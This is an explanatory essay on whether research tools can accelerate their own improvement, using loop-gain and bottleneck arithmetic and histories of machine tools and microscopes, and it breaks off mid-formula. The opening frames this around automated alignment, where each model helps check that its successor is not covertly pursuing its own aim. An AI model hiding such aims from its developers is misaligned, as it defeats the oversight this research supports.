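# Can research tools speed up their own improvement? Historical evidence and its bearing on automated alignment research

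## What does it mean for a research tool to speed up its own improvement?

In automated alignment research, AI systems do a large share of the work, from proposing ideas to running experiments and judging results. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Several plans for making very capable AI safe depend on handing this work from one generation of models to the next. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and then criticises a typical version. Many copies of one model, Agent N, work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1, and together they estimate the probability that the successor is not covertly pursuing an aim of its own. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2. The plan needs a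 trustworthy Agent 0 to start from and relies on each gap in capability staying small enough for the older model to handle. Developers are already trying parts of it. By August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had set a weaker Claude model to work on the faults of an unfinished stronger one. It wrote that month that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude does alignment research better than the best humans.

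The plan draws on an older idea, that people can use a research tool to build a better version of the same tool, and then do it again. A research tool is any instrument, machine, program or method that people use to find things out, or to make the things they need to do so. Examples include lathes, microscopes, DNA sequencers, computers, and language models that run experiments.

A feedback loop is a process in which a better tool advances research, and that research yields a better version of the same tool. The second condition is harder to meet. *Science, Labor and Scientific Progress* (Borg, 2020), a dissertation on how instruments and discoveries advance each other, describes a case that fails it. Galileo's telescope revealed the surface of the moon, but that knowledge didn't help anyone improve the telescope. Telescope makers drew on optical theory and lens grinding. When an advance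 in another field improves a tool, that is a spillover, and a tool can keep improving through spillovers for a long time. Borg's history of the clock includes an example. Engineers were already using quartz crystals to emit radio signals, thanks to an electrical effect that Pierre and Jacques Curie had discovered in the late nineteenth century, when clockmakers adopted the crystals and built clocks that kept time to a hundredth of a millisecond a day. Better clocks then made new kinds of measurement possible in astronomy, physics and chemistry, but the clockmakers had taken the crystal from radio.

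A stall is a long period in which a tool stops improving, or improves much more slowly, even though people keep working on it. A tool that everyone has lost interest in is neglected rather than stalled. A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

### Three routes from a tool to its successor

The most direct way for a tool to speed up its own improvement is to make all or part of its successor. For example, a lathe can cut the screw for the next lathe. In AI, the complete version would be a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement and says it has not yet been achieved. Partial versions are now routine, since models write much of the code that developers use to train new models.

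A tool can also speed up its own improvement indirectly, by advancing a science that engineers then use to design its successor. *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* (Mokyr 2003) traces the best-known example, the steam engine. The steam engine was not a research tool, but it improved through the same kind of loop. Blacksmiths, millwrights and instrument makers built the first engines with very little theory. In 1824 Sadi Carnot arrived at an early form of the second law of thermodynamics by comparing the fuel economy of a high-pressure engine with that of a low-pressure one. James Joule measured how work turns into heat and back, Rudolf Clausius reconciled Joule's results with Carnot's, and in 1859 William Rankine's *Manual of the Steam Engine* put the new science into a form that engineers could use. Many improvements to engines followed.

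The third route, in which people who use a tool find and repair its faults, needs no new science. An incident at Anthropic shows how this can work with an AI system. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, and it confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company says this work normally takes two to three days. The fault was in the software around the models, not in Claude, so the repair improved the tool's surroundings more than the tool itself. The incident also shows that an AI system, unlike a microscope, can be one of its own users.

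Real cases combine the routes. Gustave Adolphe Hirn, a textile manufacturer in Mulhouse, led tests on the steam engines in his own factory and used them to demonstrate the conservation of energy, so a user's tests contributed to physics. The routes also take very different amounts of time. Nicolas Appert found in 1795 that food keeps if it is sealed in bottles and heated in boiling water, but neither he nor the English firms that adapted the method to tin cans knew why. Scientists could work out the right temperatures only after Louis Pasteur's work on microorganisms in the early 1860s explained why the method worked. Most of a century after Appert's discovery, H. L. Russell of the University of Wisconsin proposed heating peas to 242 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 232, which cut the share of spoiled cans from 5% to 0.07%.

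Historians have described this two-way influence between instruments and science. Derek Price, whose argument Mokyr reports, spoke of "artificial revelation", meaning that human senses take in only a narrow slice of the world and instruments reveal the rest, often to people who were not looking for it. Nathan Rosenberg stressed that working techniques act as "focusing devices" for scientists because they raise the question of why they work. *The Economic Impact of Scientific Instrumentation Developed in Academic Laboratories* (Rosenberg, 2009) discusses how instruments spread from one discipline to another, from university laboratories into industry, and from industry back to researchers. Both Price and Rosenberg held that influence ran mainly from technology to science. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, is less sure of the direction and suggests that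 a third set of causes, above all the culture of the Enlightenment, may have driven both. Mokyr does insist that the interaction mattered, because technical progress would have run into diminishing returns and fizzled out if craftsmen had only spread and refined existing methods. This thesis is about whole economies, however, and knowledge and technique can improve each other across a society even when hardly any single instrument contributes to its own successor.

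### Would the successor have come later without the tool?

A tool can also improve year after year because somebody outside keeps paying for the work. A government might fund a hundred engineers for thirty years and get a better instrument each year, even if the old instrument contributed nothing to the new one. On a graph of performance against time, this can look exactly like a feedback loop, and the curve may even bend upward if the budget grows. The test for a loop is whether the successor would have come later if people had not had the tool. The length of that delay measures how much the tool contributed. If there would have been no delay, there was no loop, even if people used the tool often while building its successor.

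We can't rerun history, so evidence about what caused an advance has to be indirect. One useful sign that a tool was responsible is that the knowledge was within reach for a long time but nobody found it until the tool arrived. The steam engine fits this pattern. The physicist John Ziman, whom Mokyr cites, remarked that mathematicians such as Laplace or Lagrange could easily have derived the first law of thermodynamics from Newton's mechanics, but that it took engineers counting the cost of fuel to discover it. The case for a cause is weaker if someone without it got the same result at the same time. Humphry Davy, the leading scientist of the day, invented a safety lamp for miners, but the railway engineer George Stephenson designed a similar one at about the same time, which suggests that the invention didn't depend on Davy's scientific knowledge.

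Canning is harder to judge. Pasteur knew of Appert's work and eventually admitted that his own method of preserving wine was a new application of it. But wine makers and physicians had their own reasons to ask why things rot, and the germ theory would probably have arrived at about the same time without canning. If so, canning benefited from a spillover and did little to speed up its own improvement.

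The fair comparison for an AI system is with what the same researchers would have achieved with an older model and the same money and computing power. Comparing them with idle researchers is a mistake, and so is assuming that every task the model was used for would otherwise have gone undone.

### Loop gain

Even a loop that passes the test may amount to very little. Suppose that people improve a tool by one unit, say 1% in accuracy, and that the better tool then helps them to a further improvement *g* times as large. The number *g* is the loop gain, the size of the next improvement that results from one unit of improvement in the present tool. The second improvement brings a third, of size *g*², and so on, which makes the total

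T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Everything after the first term is *g* times the whole series, so T = 1 + gT, and hence T = 1/(1 − g).

With *g* = 0.5, the improvements run 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and add up to 2, so the feedback only doubles the original improvement. With *g* = 0.9 the total is 10, although the first ten improvements add up to only about 6.5. When *g* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, because each round adds as much as the last (at exactly 1) or more (above 1). Small differences in *g* therefore matter far more near 1 than elsewhere. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it from 10 to 20.

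Mokyr likewise argues that positive feedback between science and technique becomes self-sustaining only "for certain levels of the parameters". Evidence that a tool helped build its successor therefore shows that *g* is above zero, but not that it is near 1.

The same arithmetic applies to outside funding. Suppose a funder pays for one unit of improvement every year, each round of the loop takes a year, and *g* is 0.5. Progress settles at two units a year, one paid for directly by the funder and one produced by the loop. If the funder withdraws, progress halves every year toward zero. Most of the steady progress in the history of instruments could have depended on outside funding in this way, and an observer could not tell from the rate of progress alone.

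The formula leaves out how long each cycle of improvement takes. A loop like that of canning, with some seventy years between the technique and its explanation, would be slow at any gain. The formula also treats *g* as fixed, when in practice the gain may fall as people use up the easy improvements, or rise when a spillover opens new ones. Economists have tried to settle whether better tools can outpace the growing difficulty of research, using growth models and counts of discoveries.

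### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

One common reason for a falling gain is that the tool speeds up only part of the work. Let *s* be the share of a project's time that goes on tasks the tool can help with, and let the tool make those tasks *k* times faster. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, takes as long as before. The project now takes (1 − s) + s/k of its former time, so the whole becomes

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

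times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Take a project of 100 days in which 80 days go on writing code and running experiments and 20 on checking the results, and let the tool do the first part ten times faster. The 80 days shrink to 8, the 20 stay as they are, and the project takes 28 days, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. A tool of infinite speed would still leave the 20 days of checking, so the speed-up can never pass 5.

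The formula can overestimate the speedup because it assumes that the slow part stays the same size. If faster work also produces twice as much to check, the 20 days become 40, and the project is only about twice as fast as at the start. Anthropic expects roughly this problem in its own work, where human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company reports that this has already happened in computer security, where one of its models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to patching them.

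In alignment research, the value of *s* depends on what one counts as the work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making particular systems more aligned. AI agents are best suited to the experiments. Cotton-Barratt counts the design of benchmarks and other measures as conceptual work, and notes that it is often the hardest part of what researchers now call empirical research. Designing these measures also needs human judgement most, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced model. The ceiling is 5 if this portion is a fifth of the total work and 2 if it is half.

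A bottleneck also lowers the loop gain. In the 100-day project, a first tool that doubles the speed of coding and experiments cuts the time from 100 days to 60, making the project 67% faster. A later doubling, from ten times the original speed to twenty, cuts the time only from 28 days to 24, a 17% speedup. If the project is to design the tool's own successor, each doubling brings the next version forward by less than the one before, and the loop can stall even when the tool is better than ever. To restart it, people have to shorten the 20 days of checking, which a faster version of the same tool will not do.

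## How did machine tools make parts more accurate than their own?

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal, such as a lathe, a planer or a gear cutter. Every machine tool contains parts that an earlier tool cut, so machine tools are the clearest case of tools helping to make their own successors. A screw-cutting lathe turns a metal rod while a long screw, the lead screw, drives the cutting tool along it, and the tool cuts a spiral groove. The new screw is a copy of the lead screw, including its faults. Henry Maudslay built the most famous of these lathes in London around 1800, and *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* points out that it could only pass on the accuracy its maker had built into it. Each cut also adds some error of its own, so a copy of a copy ought to be worse than the original.

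People made parts more accurate than the machine tools that cut them by finding and removing the errors in each new part before it went into the next machine. Each machine could then be more accurate than the last. In 1775 Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, admired the bore of a steam cylinder because it was true to within the thickness of an old shilling. By 1882 the American physicist Henry Rowland had a screw in which he could find no error as large as a hundred-thousandth of an inch.

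### Three plates

The moving parts of a lathe or planer slide on flat guides, and the builder needs something flat to check the guides against. Rubbing two metal plates together with abrasive until they fit doesn't guarantee that they are flat, because each plate wears only where it touches the other. If one starts with a slight dome, it wears a hollow in its partner, and the two can fit perfectly while both are curved. Makers originally prepared plates in pairs and ran this risk, according to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*.

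A third plate removes the ambiguity. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three surfaces above a true plane at some point, with hollows counting as negative. Two plates fit when every bump on one meets an equal hollow on the other, so if all three pairs fit,

a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0.

The first two equations give b = −a and c = −a. The third then becomes −2a = 0, so a is zero, and so are b and c. If A were domed, B and C would both have to be hollow to fit it, and two hollow plates can't fit each other. The factor of 2 also makes faults easier to detect, because the gap between two plates with the same fault is twice the fault in either.

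In *Turning And Mechanical Manipulation*, the London toolmaker Charles Holtzapffel explained how to make straightedges by comparing three strips of mahogany, A, B and C. The worker planes A and B until their edges match, then fits C to A, which makes C a duplicate of B. If B and C touch in the middle and let light through at the ends, both are convex. The worker planes an equal amount off the middle of each until the light disappears, fits A to one of them, and tries A against the other. After three or four rounds, the strips are as straight as a joiner's plane can make them. The worker then uses them for the first test of steel straightedges.

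Iron plates take longer. The worker smears one with red colouring and oil, lays it on another so that the colour marks the high spots, and scrapes those spots down. Holtzapffel always has the worker alter the two plates that share a fault and check them against the third, which is left unchanged.

The algebra does not rule out twist, because turning a plate face down mirrors its surface. Three plates with the same twist, each with one pair of diagonally opposite corners raised, will fit together in every pairing. Rotating one plate a quarter turn brings the raised corners together and reveals the error. Weinhoffer, who describes the process stage by stage, therefore works the plates against each other in two orientations.

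Joseph Whitworth, who had worked in Maudslay's shop, made the method famous in the 1830s. Earlier makers had finished their plates by grinding, and Grace's Guide reprints Whitworth's remark that such surfaces "were never true". Grinding is hard to control, whereas a scraper removes metal only from the spot marked by the colour. Whitworth probably did not invent the comparison of three plates, since the Science Museum Group credits Maudslay with using it earlier.

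The test required some colouring matter and two more plates, and no plate had to be better than the one it was checking. Other sciences have had to find their own ways of checking an instrument without a better one, but few of these need so little equipment or are as conclusive. Making the first three plates took considerable labour, but a workshop had to do it only once. Holtzapffel advised setting one finished plate aside and using it only to make or correct others, because copying a good standard was far less trouble than making three from scratch.

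### Ramsden's circle

A circle can also be checked against itself, because its parts must add up to one full turn. Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, relied on this in the 1770s when he built a dividing engine, a machine for marking the scales of degrees on sextants and other instruments. His *Description of an Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments* (1777) describes a bell-metal wheel 45 inches across with 2,160 teeth around its rim. A screw engaged the teeth, and six turns moved the wheel by one degree. The operator fixed a blank sextant to the wheel, then repeatedly turned the screw by a set amount and scratched a line.

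The hard part was spacing the teeth. Ramsden drew a circle near the rim and divided it by hand into five parts, divided each of those into three, and then halved the parts four times, which gave 240 parts of nine teeth each. He distrusted the divisions by five and three, so he divided a second circle only by repeated halving and compared the two. He could see no difference.

Ramsden then notched a hardened steel screw so that it cut like a saw, and pressed it against the rim. He started it afresh at each of the 240 marks and turned it nine times. The 1797 encyclopaedia entry *Ramsden's Machine*, which reprints his account, explains that if the rim had been too long by a whole tooth, or ten minutes of arc, the restarts would have spread that error over 240 places, leaving two and a half seconds of arc at each. After marking the teeth, Ramsden let the screw run continuously about 300 times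 round. It always gripped several teeth at once, and never the same group for long, so a tooth that stood out lost more metal than its neighbours, and Ramsden wrote that the remaining inequalities "soon corrected themselves".

A screw or nut that bears on many threads averages their errors. If the errors in *n* threads are independent and of similar size, the error in their average is smaller by a factor of √n, so bearing on 100 threads can cut random errors to about a tenth. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the threads share. *Mathematics for modern precision engineering* (Scott and Forbes, 2012) lists averaging and the correction of scales among the long-standing mathematical aids to precision.

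### A screw better than the lead screw

Maudslay used both methods on straight screws. Holtzapffel reports that he turned the guiding screw end for end, used different stretches of it, and sometimes linked two guiding screws so that the tool followed the average of their motions. He also converted steel screws into cutting tools for making dies, which he used to smooth out small errors in other screws.

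These methods gave Maudslay a brass screw about seven feet long that differed from its intended length by less than a sixteenth of an inch. Averaging couldn't remove that error, because it ran the whole length of the screw. Gears could in principle, and Ramsden had used wheels with 198 and 200 teeth to cut a thread about one part in a hundred coarser than his guiding screw. But to correct an error of one part in a thousand, Maudslay would have needed wheels with 1,000 and 999 teeth, so he used a lever instead. Its short arm held the cutting tool, and its long arm, ten times the length, slid along a straight bar beside the lathe. If one end of the bar was set out of parallel with the screw, the lever gradually shifted the tool by a tenth of that distance as it travelled. To remove an error of a sixteenth of an inch over seven feet, Maudslay had to move one end of the bar by five-eighths of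 an inch, which is large enough to measure with a ruler.

Maudslay had to compare his screw with a standard measure to make this correction, because the length of a foot is a convention. Flatness and equal division can be tested without an outside reference, by comparing surfaces or divisions with each other.

A simple calculation shows how far such a process can go. Let *e* be the error in the current screw, *r* the fraction of it that remains after a round of measuring and correcting, and *d* the error too small for the maker's test to detect. The next screw then has an error of about *re* + *d*. If *r* is 0.1, *d* is 1 and the starting error is 1,000, the error falls to 101, 11.1, 2.1 and then 1.2, and levels off at *d*/(1 − *r*), or about 1.1. The first few rounds remove most of the error. After that, repeating the same work gains almost nothing, and only a finer test will help.

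Maudslay reached that point by 1810. He and a friend named Barton had each made a 15-inch screw, using different methods. The screws matched along their whole length when laid side by side, and both men thought them perfect. They gave the screws to Edward Troughton, a maker of astronomical instruments, who measured groups of 20, 50 or 100 threads with a pair of microscopes like those astronomers used to read their scales. Troughton found errors of every sort. Both men went back to work and eventually succeeded. Simple tests had been enough to start the loop and carry it a long way, but at this stage it depended on an instrument from another trade.

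### From astronomy to the cotton mill

Kelly and Ó Gráda (2020), in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, argue that such borrowing was the norm. A machine tool could be no more accurate than the gauges and adjusting screws that set it, and astronomers' instrument makers had been improving those since the sixteenth century. Their accuracy rose over about 350 years, by a factor of 10,000 according to one passage in the paper and 100,000 according to another. Governments that wanted better navigation provided much of the money. The Commissioners of Longitude paid Ramsden £615 and in return required him to teach up to ten other makers to build and use his engine. A London firm was still using an engine of the same general design in about 1953.

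The evidence for a transfer from instrument making to heavy engineering comes partly from people's careers. Before he opened his Manchester works in 1833, Whitworth cut brass gears for the Difference Engine, Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken many of London's best clock and instrument makers. Other links are less certain. Ramsden's all-metal screw-cutting lathe closely anticipated Maudslay's, but the historian Maurice Daumas, whom Kelly and Ó Gráda cite, suggested only that Maudslay may have known of it. This evidence doesn't show how long machine tools would have taken to develop without the instrument makers. Troughton's microscopes are better evidence on that point, because they revealed faults that two of London's best screw makers had missed.

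Everyday work in Whitworth's own shop caught up quickly. When he started, his men regarded a sixteenth of an inch as near perfection, although Maudslay had owned a micrometer accurate to a thousandth since about 1805. By the 1850s Whitworth's machines were working to a ten-thousandth, and at the Great Exhibition of 1851 he showed a measuring machine that could register a millionth. According to an account reproduced by Research Press, gearing reduced the motion so far that turning a hand wheel by one division advanced a flat steel face by a millionth of an inch toward the object under test. A small flat piece hanging in the gap fell under its own weight at one setting and stayed up one division further on. The faces had to be true planes, so the measuring machine depended on the scraped plates.

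The planing machine, which cuts large flat surfaces, was also part of this loop. Planers needed true guides, and they in turn did the rough work on castings for new surface plates. Flattening an iron surface with hammer, chisel and file cost twelve shillings a square foot. Planing cut that to one penny, a factor of 144. The last stage was still hand scraping, which a faster planer did not speed up.

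Customers paid for these improvements. Kelly and Ó Gráda trace nearly every important type of machine tool to Britain between 1820 and 1840, when engineers were trying to make interchangeable parts for iron textile machinery. By the late 1830s, British mills had 150,000 cotton power looms, and the gears on all of them wore out.

In the United States the customers were more varied. Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles sold different products but needed the same few metalworking operations, such as turning, drilling, milling and grinding. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) calls this technological convergence and explains that once specialist firms supplied the machines, a solution developed for one trade became available to all the others. *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry* (Bresnahan,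 2019) describes the result as a pool of knowledge built up by collective learning in a competitive industry. The Brown and Sharpe Manufacturing Company, for example, used its own inventions to make both sewing machines and machine tools, sold the tools to other manufacturers, and trained workers who left to found inventive firms of their own.

This extends the loop described so far beyond a single workshop. A workshop correcting its own screws would have faced only its own problems and had to pay for every solution itself.

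### Where the gains slowed

Progress sometimes slowed more from lack of demand than from technical limits. By the 1590s ordinary navigators had the backstaff, a simple device for measuring the height of the sun, and it served them well enough that navigational instruments hardly changed for a century. Development resumed when the British Admiralty and the Royal Society wanted something better, and the Navy quickly adopted John Hadley's reflecting octant of 1731.

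Physical limits were harder to overcome. Surface plates wear, so workshops had to keep correcting them. Metal also bends under its own weight. *On the Error in Standards of Linear Measure* describes how bending a measuring bar stretches one face and compresses the other, which moves the marks that define the length. Putting the marks on the plane midway between the faces solved this, because the metal there neither stretches nor compresses. Heat is a worse problem, because steel lengthens by about twelve parts in a million for each degree Celsius. A one-inch bar grows by a millionth of an inch when it warms by less than a tenth of a degree.

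All these limits affected the ruling engine, a machine that cuts thousands of parallel grooves into a metal plate to make a diffraction grating, which spreads light into its spectrum. Rowland wrote in *Preliminary notice of the results accomplished in the manufacture and theory of gratings* (1882) that mechanics had tried and failed for over a century to make a perfect screw. His own engine cut up to 43,000 lines per inch over about 6 by 4 inches, and wear of the diamond point limited the number of lines. Every grating it made was good, compared with one in four from his predecessor Lewis Rutherfurd's machine. A grating is also a severe test of the engine's screw. An error that repeats with each turn produces false lines in the spectrum, called ghosts, so physicists who used the gratings could see faults in the engine.

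Larger gratings were much harder to make. The physicist Albert Michelson, who began work on an engine in Chicago in the early twentieth century, expected to finish it in four or five months, according to his daughter. He eventually measured its screw with an interferometer, which splits a beam of light in two, recombines it, and shows movement as a shift in a pattern of bright and dark bands. A shift of one band corresponded to a hundred-thousandth of an inch, and Michelson read tenths of a band. He then built the corrections into the wheel that turned the screw and the nut that moved the carriage, much as Maudslay had used his slanted bar. His gratings came close to their theoretical performance, but making a good grating twelve inches or more across was still an unsolved problem in 1950. One builder had given up on it and gone on to complete the 200-inch telescope mirror.

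This was a real stall, and optics and electronics ended it. The new methods still relied partly on the old ones. *The testing of plane surfaces* (1912) notes that an interferometer's accuracy depended directly on the scraped or lapped guides along which its parts moved. In later ruling engines, an interferometer measures the carriage's position while the machine is running, and an electronic control moves the carriage to the correct position for each groove. *Ruled Diffraction Gratings*, published by MKS, which owns several of these engines, describes the effect as simulating a perfect screw. One of these engines, built by George Harrison at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and now guided by a laser, rules gratings up to 420 millimetres wide with almost no ghosts. Its accuracy comes from the wavelength of light, so Harrison no longer needed a screw better than the last one.

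## Why did microscopes stop improving, and what started them again?

The wavelength of light, which gave Harrison's ruling engine its accuracy, limits what an ordinary microscope can show. But microscopes stopped improving long before they came near that limit, and they stalled again several times after reaching it. The usual measure of progress is resolution, the smallest distance at which two points in a specimen still look separate. A very good lens of about 1700 resolved roughly 1,400 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and an electron microscope of 2009 resolved 0.05 nanometres.

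### A century without better lenses

The figure for 1700 comes from van Cittert's *Descriptive Catalogue of the Collection of Microscopes* (1934). Van Cittert cleaned the old microscopes at Utrecht University and looked through each one at plates ruled with finer and finer lines. The oldest, by Antonie van Leeuwenhoek of Delft, magnified 270 times and separated lines 1/700 of a millimetre apart, even though its lens was badly scratched. Van Cittert judged it one of the best microscopes made before 1830. Makers spent the eighteenth century improving stands and focusing mechanisms, and lenses failed to improve partly because makers neglected them. For example, they nearly always mounted lenses with one flat side the wrong way round because that was convenient.

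Other faults were harder to fix. The compound microscope was easier to use than Leeuwenhoek's single tiny lens, but its eyepiece enlarged every error of the objective, the lens nearest the specimen. Glass bends blue light more than red, so colours focus at different distances and the image has coloured fringes. Light passing through the edge of a lens also focuses nearer the lens than light passing through the middle, an error known as spherical aberration. Makers reduced both errors with a small aperture that blocked light from the edge, but this made resolution worse. In 1823 the zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that all animal tissues consist of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology* (Bracegirdle, 1977) attributes the globules to flaws in his lenses.

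The cure for the colour error came from telescopes. An achromatic lens joins a convex lens of one glass to a concave lens of another, chosen so that their colour errors cancel while some focusing power remains. Telescope makers could make these lenses well by 1760, but microscopes needed much smaller ones, which were harder to make, and François Beeldsnijder did not produce an achromatic microscope objective until about 1791. Spherical aberration remained. In 1824 the physicist Augustin Fresnel found that the newest achromatic lenses were no better than the old kind at magnifications above 200. Makers stacked several small achromatic lenses to magnify more, but the lenses' spherical aberrations added up, and an 1837 microscope by Chevalier, one of the best makers of the day, still resolved less detail than Leeuwenhoek's.

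J. J. Lister, a wine merchant who worked on microscopes in his spare time, discovered that an achromatic lens has two points at which its spherical error nearly vanishes. A second lens that receives light from one of those points adds magnification without adding error. Lister published this in 1830, and Giovanni Battista Amici designed objectives whose parts cancelled one another's errors. By 1840, good microscopes were easy to buy.

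The achromatic lens was therefore a spillover. Lister's own contribution is closer to the third route in the opening section, in which a user repairs a tool's faults, because he also did research with his microscopes. In 1827 he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin published the first accurate descriptions of a range of tissues, with no globules. Their work founded a science, but knowing the structure of tissues didn't help anyone make better lenses.

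### Calculated lenses and new glass

Carl Zeiss opened a workshop in Jena in 1846 and began making compound microscopes in 1857. His craftsmen tried lenses in different combinations until the image looked good, so every objective was different. According to Wimmer's short history of the firm, *Vom Handwerk zur Wissenschaft*, this dissatisfied Zeiss, who turned to the physicist Ernst Abbe for a theory of how a microscope forms an image. From 1872 the firm sold only lenses that Abbe had designed by calculation. Some competitors advertised that their microscopes did not rely on calculations from Jena.

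ZEISS's web page *Ernst Abbe* credits the calculated lenses with vastly better optical properties from the start, but Abbe later wrote that a good craftsman could still keep up at that point. Van Cittert's measurements support Abbe. A microscope Hartnack built in about 1870 already reached the theoretical limit at low magnifications, and a new one from a famous factory some 65 years later gave exactly the same results in the same test. So at first, calculation did more to help makers reproduce good lenses than to improve them.

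The next bottleneck was the glass. According to a history of optics from Florida State University, Abbe's theory was sound, but he could not reach many of its limits with the glass then available. The chemist Otto Schott began working with Zeiss and Abbe in 1882, systematically varying the composition of the glasses he melted, and their joint glassworks opened in 1884. Two years later Zeiss introduced the apochromat, an objective with much fuller colour correction. Wimmer describes it as far superior to anything made by craft methods, and rival firms had to adopt scientific design or go out of business.

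The microscope itself contributed little to this work. Abbe did, however, build new measuring instruments in the same workshop, including a refractometer (1869), which measures how strongly a material bends light, and an apertometer (1870), which measures the cone of light that an objective accepts. Biologists contributed mainly as customers. The bacteriologist Robert Koch told the firm that he owed much of his success to its microscopes, and discoveries like his presumably helped sales. The firm's revenue rose from 12,618 marks in 1862 to more than 5 million in 1904/05, although by then it also sold binoculars and camera lenses.

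### Abbe's limit

Abbe's theory also showed where this progress would end. Light that passes through a pattern of fine lines splits into several beams, and the finer the lines, the wider the angles between the beams. The objective can form an image of the lines only if it catches at least two neighbouring beams. If the lines are a distance *d* apart and two neighbouring beams leave at angles θ₁ and θ₂ to the axis of the microscope, then

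n(sin θ₂ − sin θ₁) = λ/d,

where λ is the wavelength and *n* measures how strongly the air, water or oil in front of the lens bends light. Suppose the lens accepts light up to an angle α on either side of the axis. The widest pair of beams it can catch has one at −α and the other at +α, which makes the left side 2*n* sin α. The quantity *n* sin α is the numerical aperture, NA, so the finest pattern the microscope can resolve is

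d = λ/(2NA).

In air, NA cannot exceed 1. A drop of oil between lens and specimen, which Zeiss introduced in 1877–78, raises the limit to about 1.5. For 550-nanometre green light and a very good oil lens with an NA of 1.4, *d* is 550/2.8, or about 200 nanometres. Most viruses and all proteins are smaller than that. Further work on glass or lens shapes could hardly improve resolution, so microscopists had to use shorter waves or find specimens to which the formula did not apply in the usual way.

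### Electrons, and sixty years with a bad lens

The shorter waves came from physics. *From Micrometer to Sub-Angstroem Resolution* traces the electron microscope to Louis de Broglie's 1924 proposal that particles such as electrons behave as waves, and to Hans Busch's 1926 demonstration that a magnetic coil focuses electrons as a glass lens focuses light. Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll built the first electron microscope in 1931. Abbe's theory explained why shorter waves would help, but neither de Broglie's nor Busch's discovery depended on a microscope.

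An electron accelerated through 200,000 volts has a wavelength of about 0.0025 nanometres, some 200,000 times shorter than that of green light. But errors in their lenses meant electron microscopes could only resolve details about 100 wavelengths apart, or 0.25 nanometres, too coarse to separate the atoms in many materials. In 1936 the physicist Otto Scherzer proved that a round magnetic lens always has colour and spherical errors if its field is steady and there is no electric charge in the beam's path. Nobody could build the equivalent of the concave glass lens that cancels the errors of a convex one. In 1947 Scherzer showed that giving up any one of these conditions would make correction possible, and he proposed adding non-round elements with several poles arranged around the beam.

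Fifty years passed before a corrector improved a microscope's best resolution. Harald Rose, a physicist who helped design that corrector, shows in *The Long-Lasting Struggle to Achieve Atomic-Resolution Microscopy by Correcting the Aberrations* that the principle was sound all along. R. Seeliger began building Scherzer's corrector in 1948, and it produced a spherical error opposite to the lens's, as intended. The image was no sharper, because vibration and unsteady currents blurred it more than the lens did. In 1956 G. Möllenstedt used a beam so wide that the lens error became the main source of blur. The same corrector then improved the resolution about sevenfold, but only compared with an image he had deliberately made worse.

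This bottleneck differs slightly from the one in the opening section. A corrector was almost useless until other people had made the rest of the microscope stable, because independent sources of blur combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the lens contributes 3 units of blur and vibration contributes 4, the total is 5, and a perfect corrector reduces it only to 4. If engineers first cut the blur from vibration to 1, the total is about 3.2, and the same corrector reduces it to 1.

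Later attempts failed in similar ways. Rose adds that builders underestimated outside disturbances and could not measure precisely enough how the parts were aligned. The apparatus also drifted before anyone adjusting it by hand could find and remove the remaining errors. A group in Darmstadt corrected both errors at once in a test microscope, but the project ended after Scherzer's death in 1982. Funding agencies around the world then refused to pay for more correctors, so a lack of money also held back progress.

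The Volkswagen Foundation took the risk of funding the work in 1991, after Rose had devised a simpler corrector. In July 1997 Rose, Maximilian Haider, Knut Urban and their colleagues improved the resolution of a 200,000-volt microscope from 0.24 to about 0.12 nanometres. Ondrej Krivanek succeeded with a scanning electron microscope the next year. Scientific American Custom Media's *Visualizing New Frontiers* reports that senior scientists had warned him such a project would ruin his career. After these successes, funding was easier to find. An American project reached 0.05 nanometres in 2009, still about 25 times the wavelength of the electrons it used.

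*Emergence of Aberration Correctors for Electron Lenses* attributes the long wait for correctors largely to inadequate computing. Designers needed computers to simulate electron paths, control the machining of parts and adjust lens currents. The stall therefore ended mostly through a spillover from computing. The microscope also contributed, since operators diagnose a corrector's remaining errors largely from its images.

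### Molecules that switch on and off

Electron beams destroy living cells, so biologists still wanted a better light microscope. They got one, although Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) points out that Abbe's limit still holds. The limit prevents a microscope from separating two close points that shine at the same time, but it can tell them apart if they shine at different times. Fluorescent molecules, which absorb light of one colour and emit another, make this possible. Stefan Hell, Eric Betzig and W. E. Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for two ways of doing it.

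Hell's method, which he proposed with Jan Wichmann in 1994, uses two laser beams. The first excites the molecules in a spot about 200 nanometres wide. The second is dark at its centre and makes the surrounding molecules give up their energy before they can fluoresce, which leaves only a small central region glowing. The microscope scans that region across the specimen. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) gives the width of the region as

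d = λ/(2NA√(1 + I/Iₛ)),

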